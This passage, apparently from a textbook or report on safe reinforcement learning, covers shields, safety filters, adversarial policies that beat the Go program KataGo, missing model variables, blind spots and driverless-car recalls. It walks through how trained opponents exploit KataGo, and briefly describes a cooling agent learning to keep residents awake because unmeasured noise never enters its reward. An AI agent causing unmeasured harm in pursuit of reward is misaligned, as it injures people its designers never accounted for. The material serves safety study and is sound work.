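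The verification competition contains an example of this problem. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting the input in whichever direction brings the output closest to breaking the claim. It found 662 counterexamples on a set of sentence classifiers, as many as any other tool, but none on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from this kind of search. α,β-CROWN found 45 on that benchmark.

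Using several different searches makes it less likely that they all miss the same failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for varied situations that a policy handles badly, without needing to train an opponent.

### Checking Atari agents against safety rules

In old video games, testers can sometimes check every possible run. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and tested six trained agents against them. Some properties, such as not losing a life, applied to many games, while others, such as not stepping out of bounds in a basketball game, applied to only one. Software checked whether each state was safe using the number of lives, the score and the screen image.

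An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold about $10^{308}$ different combinations of values. The researchers could ignore nearly all of them because the games and the trained agents were deterministic once play had started. The only variation came from waiting for different lengths of time before the agent took over, which gave 30 starting states per game. The researchers ran each agent from all 30 until the game ended, so an agent that passed was certain to be safe when started from any of them. The results don't cover the many Atari experiments that repeat some of the agent's actions at random.

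Of the 42 properties, 24 failed for every agent and only four held for every agent. In the study's longer preprint (2021), which lists 43 properties and seven agents, the agents passed 72 of 301 checks. Some properties were extremely hard to satisfy, such as getting a strike with every ball in *Bowling*, so these numbers make the agents look more reckless than they were. But the agents also broke easy rules. In *Assault*, a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life. Every agent let the gun overheat, although a brief pause in firing would have prevented it.

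Agents that earned more reward also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69. This makes sense, since losing lives usually lowers the score. But even agents that played very well on average could still behave unsafely.

The researchers then added a shield that looked a few steps ahead. Before each move, it used the game's emulator to simulate what could happen next, and blocked any action that had no safe continuation. The agent took the action it ranked highest among those left. If no action was safe, the shield blocked nothing. Looking five steps ahead with 18 possible actions can mean trying $18^5$ sequences, or about 1.9 million. The shield usually needed far fewer, because it first tried the actions the agent would have chosen, which were normally safe.

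With the shield, every agent satisfied all the "shallow" properties, those whose violation always results from a mistake in the previous ten frames. The shield also enabled agents to satisfy some harder properties that they had nearly satisfied without it. But an agent trained by deep Q-learning violated 26 properties in every run, with or without the shield. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw, when the throw can no longer be corrected.

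This shield had a perfect model because it used the game's own emulator. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaced the emulator with a learned model and trained additional networks to estimate the danger beyond the simulated steps. These networks let the shield look further ahead, but its predictions can be wrong.

### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

The board game Go has no hidden states and no unclear rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The game has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and a program can list every legal move in each. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have been far better than any human for years.

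Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. The opponents made only legal moves and played badly enough for human amateurs to beat them easily, but they had learned to exploit specific weaknesses in KataGo. During training, they played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to find out how it would play in any position.

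The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. This rule, in effect an action mask, eliminated the problem without making KataGo noticeably weaker.

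The researchers repeated the attack on the masked program and found a different weakness. The new opponent let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it. This opponent won all 1,048 games against the masked program when the program played without look-ahead. It also won 72% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the same trick without help from a computer.

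Testing KataGo against ordinary opponents would probably never have exposed this, because good players have no reason to play that way. A long winning record puts a low upper limit on KataGo's chance of losing to similar opponents, but not on its chance of losing to one that has learned to look for its mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to include positions with dangerous rings in its training. The researchers also trained a version of their own through nine rounds, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, so the researchers trained new attackers:

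| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

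KataGo plays better than any human even when it searches only 512 positions per move. The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat. For the last defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness, but attackers beat the new version with rings too.

The defences gave some protection, since new attackers won less often when KataGo looked further ahead. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to defend against after a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize the particular rings it had trained on rather than the general danger. The ban on early passing worked better because the researchers could state exactly when passing was a mistake. Such a rule is harder to write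 for rings, because whether a ring is in danger depends on the stones around it.

This matters more for agents that face people who can learn their weaknesses. Wind doesn't adapt to a drone's policy, so the drone may never meet the conditions that would defeat it. But a self-driving car shares the road with people who may learn that it always gives way, and a trading agent has competitors who profit from its mistakes. Developers of such agents should also test them against opponents trained to beat them, and train new opponents whenever the agent changes.

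## What goes wrong when the model omits real conditions?

The rules of Go are a complete model of the game, which helps anyone testing a Go program because no move can have an effect that the rules leave out. Cars and drones have no such model, so their designers decide which parts of the world to include, and a shield, safety filter or simulator accounts only for those parts. If the model omits a condition that matters, a filter can do every calculation correctly and still allow a crash.

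### A car on ice

The filter for the car approaching an obstacle assumes braking at 5 m/s², so at 20 m/s with a gap of 54.35 m it allows half a second of acceleration. The car is then travelling at 21 m/s with 44.1 m left, just enough to stop at the assumed braking rate, and the filter commands full braking.

Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It then reaches the obstacle at

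$$\sqrt{21^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 44.1} = \sqrt{264.6} \approx 16.3 \text{ m/s}$$

which is almost 60 km/h. The filter had checked both the acceleration and the braking, and both had passed.

According to the model, half a second of braking should have slowed the car to 18.5 m/s, but it is still doing 20 m/s with 33.85 m left. Stopping from that speed takes 40 m under the model, so no action passes the check. This is the first sign of trouble in the filter's calculations, and it comes far too late because the car needs 100 m to stop on this ice. Braking immediately when the gap was 54.35 m would still have led to an impact at about 13.5 m/s. To avoid a collision, the car had to start braking while the gap was at least 100 m, when all the filter's measurements looked normal.

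Lowering the filter's braking figure to 2 m/s² would prevent this crash. But a car doing 20 m/s could then accelerate only if the gap were at least 120.5 m, even on a dry road. To treat dry and icy roads differently, the filter would need the road surface as a variable in its state, and the car would need a way to measure it.

### Four kinds of omission

A shield's model can leave something out of its states, its transitions, the effects of its actions or its list of unsafe states. The table gives an example of each from the drone grid. In every example, the action east is removed in 3A so that a collision is impossible in the model.

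| Omission | Example | Why the shield doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is missing | The wind carries the drone further when it has a bulky package | Flights with and without the package are the same state, so the shield allows the same actions in both |
| A transition is missing or has the wrong probability | A rare gust carries the drone two columns east | North from 3A can now end in 5B, but the shield allows it |
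| An action has an effect that the model lacks | The rotors blow loose sheeting off a roof in 2B | The model records only the drone's position |
| An unsafe state counts as safe | Builders have put up a crane in 3B since someone drew the map | The shield keeps the drone away only from cells that the map marks |

Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly marks a state as safe, the shield won't stop the agent from reaching it. They add that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

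*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives examples from several fields. A diabetes simulator may get the body's reaction to exercise wrong. A driving simulator may include how pedestrians move but leave out the expressions and gestures that show someone is about to cross. It may also reduce driving to three actions, such as moving one lane left, moving one lane right or staying put, when a real car needs an exact steering angle.

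These kinds of omission overlap, and one can look like another. An engineer who sees the car overshoot on ice may conclude that the braking figure is wrong and lower it a little, even though it was right for dry roads. The new figure may still be much too high for ice.

### When more data doesn't help

Designers can also learn a model from records of what happened in the past. More records of the same kind can make an overcautious shield less strict, but they can't supply a missing variable. Linial and colleagues show this with a small calculation about two actions and a hidden factor, which fits a doctor who chooses between two treatments:

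| Patients | Share of all patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | Doctor gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | B |
| Severe cases | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | A |

Treatment A is better than treatment B for every patient, but the doctor gave A only to the severe cases. If the records leave out how ill each patient was, they show A working a quarter of the time and B a third of the time, so an agent that learns from them will choose B. Giving B to every patient would succeed in 5 cases out of 18, while giving A to every patient would succeed in 5 out of 12. With a million more records, the agent would only estimate the same misleading rates more precisely.

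Statisticians call the missing factor a hidden confounder, and driving data can contain one too. If human drivers slow down on icy roads and nobody records the ice, braking at low speed will look less effective than it is on a dry road, and the data will contain few examples of fast driving on ice.

### One simulated state, many real ones

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the problem of missing variables. Its main example is an agent that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, with an ambulance close by, the agent confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. It has no variable for emergency vehicles, so its state is the same with or without the ambulance.

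Let $\phi$ be the function that turns a real state into the simulated state that the agent perceives. Many real states can map to the same simulated state. Let $U(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real state $s$, and 0 if it is acceptable. For an agent with policy $\pi$, a simulated state $\hat{s}$ is a blind spot if

$$U(s, \pi(\hat{s})) = 1 \quad \text{for at least one real state } s \text{ with } \phi(s) = \hat{s}$$

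Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the agent's policy as well as its model. If the agent were going to pull over anyway, omitting the ambulance from the model would do no harm, and the state wouldn't be a blind spot.

More training in the simulator can't remove a blind spot of this kind. The policy receives the same input with and without the ambulance, so it has to respond the same way, although the right responses differ. Retraining on real roads doesn't solve this either unless someone adds the missing variable. Without it, the agent could learn to pull over every time or never, and both are bad. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict where the blind spots are. The agent asks a person what to do when it reaches a likely one.

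This second model learns from labels given by an expert who can see the real state. A single "unacceptable" label proves that a simulated state is a blind spot, because the definition requires only one bad case, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that it isn't. Suppose an ambulance is nearby in one of every 200 real situations that look the same to the agent. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes about 600 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing the ambulance at least once, and someone who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to check a single state that many times.

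The method also assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent can perceive. An agent that can't recognize ambulances may still detect that a vehicle is large or a certain colour, and the second model can learn that such vehicles call for caution. The car on ice might have a thermometer, whose readings the model could use in the same way. If nothing the car senses changes with the ice, the model can only mark all roads as suspect or none.

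### Two games with a hidden feature

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their method on two simple games. For each, they trained an agent on one version of the game and used a changed version as the "real world". Another program, trained on the changed version, served as the expert.

In Catcher, the agent perceives the positions of a paddle and falling fruit, and moves the paddle to get under the fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it, but it can't tell good fruit from bad. In a variant of FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and earns points for flying high. In the changed version, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't perceive what a pipe is made of.

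The most natural forms of feedback, demonstrations and corrections, come from watching someone act. In a demonstration, the expert plays and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. Both actions may be fine, so in a second version the expert also reviews the differences. With corrections, the agent plays and the expert interrupts it when it does something unacceptable.

An algorithm then estimates how unreliable the labels are and combines each state's labels into one. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learns from the combined labels to predict labels for states that nobody has labelled. Because blind spots are rare, a model could score well by classifying every state as safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the examples of blind spots in the training data and afterwards adjusted the threshold for flagging a state as a blind spot.

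The results below are for a lenient expert, who objects only to serious mistakes. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms.

| Feedback | Catcher: F1 score on new states | FlappyBird: reward | FlappyBird: how often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
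| Demonstrations with review | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best, closing 58% of the gap in reward between never asking for help and always asking, while the agent asked only 14% of the time. But a reward of −125 still means that the agent often flew into danger.

Demonstrations worked less well because a good player stays away from danger. The expert in Catcher moved away from bad fruit early, so the agent received no labels for the states close to the fruit, which it was going to enter. Reviewing the demonstrations made things worse. In FlappyBird, the expert confirmed that the agent's different opening moves were acceptable, which removed the warnings that would have made it ask for help. The agent then flew high, into states the expert had never visited. The records from the cooling sites had a similar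 gap, because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same actions.

When the researchers labelled randomly chosen states, the F1 scores in Catcher rose to between 0.70 and 0.83. This suggests that the main difficulty was which states the labels came from, not how the model learned from them. But nobody can collect labels by placing a real car in random traffic situations, especially dangerous ones.

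The games had only three and five variables, and the researchers hid the missing feature themselves, so the experiments show only that the method can work when an expert knows what to look for. A human supervisor who has never thought about ice would label the car's acceleration acceptable. A supervisor who waited for the car to misbehave on the icy road would also have corrected it too late.

### Things that don't affect the reward

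Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied variables that a simulator's designers had left out. More recent work also covers variables that a learned model itself discards. Some agents plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of their actions. MuZero, a program that plans by searching through possible moves, has a world model that learns only what is useful for planning towards reward and doesn't reproduce what the agent observes. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model may be sufficient for the task but not for safety, since two situations can have the same expected reward but different safe actions.

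Suppose a drone earns reward for fast deliveries. The journey takes equally long over an empty street and a crowded one, so a model that predicts reward can treat the two streets as the same state without losing accuracy. The difference matters only if the drone falls. Improving the predictions of delivery times would never make the model distinguish the two streets, and a shield that used this model's states couldn't keep the drone away from crowds.

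People can make the same mistake when they simplify a model by hand. Könighofer and colleagues say a shield can ignore temperature and the drone's destination. This is right for their example, where the only rule is not to hit a building. But cold weather drains batteries faster, so temperature would matter if someone added a rule that the drone must land before its battery runs out. Each new safety rule therefore requires rechecking which variables the model can omit.

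To find out which errors matter, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing two models and counting a difference as "decision-critical" if it changes a safety decision, such as which plans are allowed or which is safest. Suppose one model of the car assumes braking at 5 m/s² and another assumes 4.9 m/s². With a gap of 200 m at 20 m/s, both allow acceleration, so the difference has no effect. At 54.35 m, only the first allows it, because the second requires 55.25 m. This test is more useful than an average prediction error, which treats both situations alike. However, it can't reveal a condition that both models omit, and two models from the same team may well omit the same things.

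### Damage that the model can't record

An agent can also harm things that its model leaves out. If the drone blows sheeting off a roof and the model records only the drone's position, the state is the same before and after. Everything calculated from the state is then the same too, including the reward $r$ and the safety margin $h$:

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; r(\phi(s),a) = r(\phi(s'),a) \;\text{ and }\; h(\phi(s)) = h(\phi(s'))$$

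A penalty for damage would never apply, the recorded cost would be zero, which would satisfy any limit on average cost, and a shield would detect no unsafe state to avoid. The agent's record would look perfect, and the designers would learn about the sheeting only if somebody complained.

Training can steer an agent towards harm that its model omits. For example, a cooling agent might save 0.1% of the energy by running all its cooling towers at night, while the fans keep people in nearby flats awake. If nobody measures the noise, only the saving affects the agent's reward, so it will learn to run the towers every night, and would do so even for a much smaller saving. Wang and colleagues describe a related effect with learned models, in which planners tend to select actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so they can end up favouring actions the model is wrong about.

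Limits on actions can help here even when limits on states can't. If the agent can't run more than one tower at night, the other towers make no noise, whether or not the model includes noise. The limit also prevents effects that nobody has thought of, as long as they come from the forbidden action. But it is hard to know which actions to forbid, because they all look harmless in the model.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

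Driverless cars provide some of the best-documented cases of missing conditions, because investigators and regulators publish what went wrong. These cars combine sensors, learned classifiers, maps, planning software and hand-written rules, so they aren't pure reinforcement-learning agents, and the official documents on the cases below don't attribute any of the failures to reinforcement learning. The cases show which conditions professional teams leave out of their models, and how software acts when it relies on an incomplete model. Both are relevant to shields and filters, since people have to write or check their models too. The cases don't show how often reinforcement-learning agents have blind spots, or whether a shield would have prevented these failures.

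On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had met all of Uber's written conditions for testing. It was on a mapped city road, in dry weather, within the limit of 45 mph (20 m/s), and Uber allowed testing at night.

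NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
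| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The software predicted movement from an object's class and its past positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road. In MDP terms, the state no longer contained all the past information that affected the future.

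The design also assigned no explicit goal, such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and could follow their movement. An NTSB report released before the final one was blunter, finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

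The car was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact and could have stopped in about 42 m, even though the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly braking could build up. It didn't brake because, until she was partly in its lane, every path it predicted for her was outside its own. A safety filter that used the same predictions would also have approved driving on.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then it was too late to avoid the crash. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

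According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the human operator had been looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The missing condition was therefore only part of the explanation. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes.

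### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

Recalls show that designers keep discovering such conditions after years of driving. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

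This car detected the water, but its software allowed the wrong action, so adding another sensor wouldn't necessarily have helped. A model can include floods and still treat driving slowly into one as acceptable.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. An advantage of written operating limits is that a company can tighten them within hours, long before it has software that handles the new condition. But the limits work only where the company can tell in advance that a flood is likely.

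In June 2026, a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no traffic cones around it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox looked for similar events and found none, which is consistent with the condition being too rare to show up in ordinary driving. It released a software update for its 105 affected vehicles within a month.

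Fixing one gap doesn't always fix similar ones. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In seven cases on one day, they passed between the cones that closed a lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognize the zones or prioritized avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, Waymo had updated all its driverless cars to recognize construction zones better and to slow down if they might be in one.

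In November, days after California banned its cars from freeways, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The June update evidently hadn't covered every way of closing a lane. A second recall the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of affected vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet.

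## Can a proof cover conditions missing from the model?

On the day a flood swept away one of its cars, Waymo restricted where they could drive, but it learned what to restrict only because of the flood. People want a proof of safety to cover situations before anyone has met them. How far it can do so depends on its assumptions.

### The "if" in every guarantee

The guarantees for shields and safety filters all have the form "if the model is accurate, the agent stays safe". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the general notation:

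$$E, M \models P$$

Here $M$ is the system (such as a drone's policy and its shield), $P$ is the property to prove, $E$ describes the environment, and $\models$ means "satisfies". Engineers write out $E$ to make their assumptions about the world explicit.

If $E$ is wrong, the statement is still true, but it can't be used to predict what will happen. The proof for the car that hit the obstacle on ice was valid, but it assumed the car could brake at 5 m/s². The proof also didn't imply that it would crash on ice, since at a low enough speed the car would have stopped in time.

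A simple sum shows how much this matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proven limit on the risk of failure per trip when the model is right, and $q$ the chance that a trip includes a relevant condition that the model omits. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + q$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $q$ is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.1001%. A better proof that reduces $\varepsilon$ to one in a billion only lowers this to 0.1000001%. Any further gain requires reducing $q$, which the proof doesn't estimate.

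*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains why $q$ was less of a problem in the classic successes of verification. A device driver's environment, for example, can affect it only through a well-defined interface. For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables. The paper calls this the problem of unknown variables, and separates it from uncertainty about things the designers have listed, such as how a human driver will behave.

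Designers who know about wind but not its strength can make a proof cover a range of strengths, but they can't extend it to cranes if they have never thought of them. Seshia and colleagues think that unconditional safety will probably remain unprovable for complex AI systems, even if researchers solve every other problem of specification and verification.

### A set in place of each probability

A robust MDP handles uncertainty about listed states by replacing each transition probability with a set of possible values. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields on such models. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator, count the results, and use the counts to calculate an interval for each probability. They build the shield as if an opponent picked the worst values in those intervals and could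 pick differently at every step.

The simpler method is to treat the observed frequency, called a point estimate, as the true probability. Suppose the true probability that wind displaces the drone on a flight north from 4A is 5%, and the shield's risk limit is 4%, so the shield should block north there. In 44% of samples of 100 flights, the wind would displace the drone four times or fewer, and a shield built on the point estimate would allow north.

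If the wind displaces the drone in 3 of 100 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the displacement probability is 0.6% to 8.5%. The robust shield uses the upper bound, 8.5%, and blocks moving north. With 500 displacements in 10,000 flights, the interval narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%, so the shield becomes much less restrictive while remaining safe.

All the intervals have to be right at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, the simplest way to be 95% confident in the whole model is to make each interval 99.995% reliable, which makes the intervals wider. If a result never occurs in 100 tries, the upper limit on its probability is 3.6% for a single 95% interval, but about 10% for a 99.995% interval.

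### Spending a risk budget

The shield also has to limit the risk of the whole run, which a shield that judges each step alone can't do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rule that it may still use. When the agent acts, it also divides its budget $y$ among the possible next states. If $v(s')$ is the budget it assigns to state $s'$, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ only if

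$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities, and the opponent chooses the ones that give the maximum. A state that breaks the rule always requires a budget of 1. Every other state must receive a budget at least equal to the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from there, so that the agent always has an allowed choice.

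Suppose an agent passes through four states and can choose a harmless action A or an action B that fails 10% of the time. If the total probability of failure is limited to 10%, taking B once uses all of it ($0.1 \times 1$), so the agent has to take A from then on.

Uncertainty makes the risk budget run out sooner. Suppose the limit is 20%. If B fails exactly 10% of the time, the agent can take it twice, for a total risk of 19%. If the designers know only that B fails between 8% and 12% of the time, the shield must use 12%. The budget $v$ left after one use must satisfy $0.12 + 0.88v \le 0.2$, so it is about 9%. That isn't enough to take B again, although the agent could still flip a weighted coin between A and B.

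The proof relies on the expected budget never rising above its starting value, whatever the opponent does. A run that has broken the rule has a budget of 1 and no run has a negative budget, so the probability of breaking the rule can't exceed the starting budget. This bound holds for every policy that follows the shield, and it also applies to the real environment if the true probabilities lie inside the sets.

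Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield allows every policy that is safe for the robust model. This is consistent with the two-state example from Heck and colleagues. In that example, the shield had no information about whether the agent would also have taken the fatal action in the other state, but here the agent has to set a budget for each state beforehand. With a limit of 50%, it can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other, and the shield then allows the fatal action only in the state with a budget of 1.

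### Robust shields and point estimates in tests

The researchers compared robust shields with shields built on point estimates in six small environments, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In one environment, Pac-Man had to collect coins and avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 95%. Leaving out the coins reduced the shield's model to 4,624 states.

The robust shields met the required probability in every environment where the researchers could build them. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With small and moderate samples, the shields built on point estimates often failed to meet it, even when their agents earned high rewards, as in Pac-Man. Agents with robust shields earned somewhat less reward when data were scarce, but as the samples grew, their rewards approached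 those of an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities.

The measured safety rates are rough, because each came from 15 episodes and the researchers ran each experiment with only three random seeds. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes would have no violations in 15 episodes about a fifth of the time. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the robust shields are safe, and the experiments mainly show how much data the shields need and how much they reduce reward.

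### What the sets leave out

Samples can't prove that a transition never happens, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 370 flights that all end in the same cell are enough to rule out any other result with 97.5% confidence. If it is one in a million, it takes about 3.7 million flights. A gust rarer than the assumed minimum could go undetected even if the designers follow the method carefully.

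More samples don't correct for a hidden variable either, as with the doctor's records. Suppose one flight in ten carries a bulky package, and the wind displaces the drone in 32% of those flights and 2% of the others, or 5% overall. If nobody records the package, 10,000 flights give an interval of about 4.6% to 5.4% for the displacement rate. That interval contains neither of the real rates, and a shield that relied on it would greatly underestimate the chance of displacement whenever the drone carried a package.

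An engineer could instead choose the set by judgement and let the probability lie anywhere from 0 to 35%. The proof would then hold with and without the package, even if the engineer was only allowing for bad weather. Similarly, a car designed to be safe when it can brake at only 2 m/s² is safe on the icy road, and also on wet leaves or with worn brakes if it can still brake at 2 m/s². A proof can therefore cover a condition that nobody listed, if the condition's effects on the listed variables stay within the bounds.

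This doesn't help with a crane that makes a "free" cell unsafe, because the states, actions and unsafe states are still the ones the designers wrote down. Designers also can't solve the problem by widening every set until it covers everything. If an opponent could move the drone to any cell at any time, every cell would be dangerous. Seshia and colleagues warn that models which allow too much behaviour produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

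### Old records and live experience

Two other shields from 2026 estimate their probabilities from different data:

| Shield | Source of the data | Known in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Simulator, before training | States, actions, unsafe states, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Limit on the risk of the whole run, with 95% confidence in the tests |
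| *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Fixed records of an earlier policy | States, actions, unsafe states, possible transitions | Limit on future risk, judged anew at each step, with 90% confidence in the tests |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The agent's own experience during training | States, actions, unsafe states, possible transitions | None with the default way of estimating intervals |

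The offline shield needs only existing records, so it is useful where nobody can experiment. In one test, the researchers ran each method 1,000 times on a larger Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states. The worst ten runs with the shield did better on average than a typical run without it, at every dataset size tested.

Brorholt and colleagues address a harder problem with their adaptive shield, because the agent must act before it has any data. The shield starts out cautious, and the researchers recalculate it every 1,000 episodes. To keep the agent from getting stuck, they let it choose a random action in 5% of steps, even one the shield would block. The agent learns more this way, but the shield doesn't protect it during those steps.

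In one task, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. The shield had a risk limit of 5%, yet the finished policies failed in 8.3% of flights. The shield often found no action that met the limit, and then allowed the least risky ones. Recalculating the shield more often raised the failure rate, which was 7.0% with updates every 2,000 episodes and 12.9% with updates every 250.

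Brorholt and colleagues attribute the surprising results in this task to the agent's early habits. The agent finds a mediocre route and uses it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Better routes still have wide intervals and look more dangerous, so the shield keeps the agent on the mediocre one. A shield that avoids uncertain routes can therefore keep an agent on a familiar route that is more dangerous.

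### Several models at once

Designers may not know which of several models is right. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts the agent with all of them, each with its own safety proof. At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. It then compares what happened with each model's predictions and discards the models that were wrong.

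Suppose the car starts with three models of the road. It is driving at 20 m/s and decides every half second:

| Model | Full braking | Speed after half a second of full braking | Gap needed to accelerate for half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 17.5 m/s | 54.35 m |
| Wet | 3.5 m/s² | 18.25 m/s | 73.25 m |
| Icy | 2 m/s² | 19 m/s | 120.5 m |

At first, the car may accelerate only if the gap is at least 120.5 m. If it brakes for half a second and slows to 17.5 m/s, it can discard the wet and icy models and use the looser limits for a dry road. Fulton and Platzer's active version of the algorithm favours safe actions that distinguish between the models, as braking does here.

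The proof assumes that one of the models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the agent never discards it. Every action the agent takes is safe under all the remaining models, including the accurate one, and so is safe in reality. The proof also assumes that at least one action is safe under every remaining model. There may be no such action if one model predicts that an obstacle will move left and another predicts that it will move right.

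Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command. In 1,000 episodes, the agent never broke the safety rule, while an earlier method that also used verified models had 204 more crashes. The test didn't show what happens when every model is wrong, because one of the models allowed for the unknown factor.

Black ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s² would be such a case. After half a second of braking, the car would still be travelling at 19.5 m/s and would have to discard all three models. It would detect that something was wrong, but it would need 200 m to stop, and none of the proofs required it to keep that distance.

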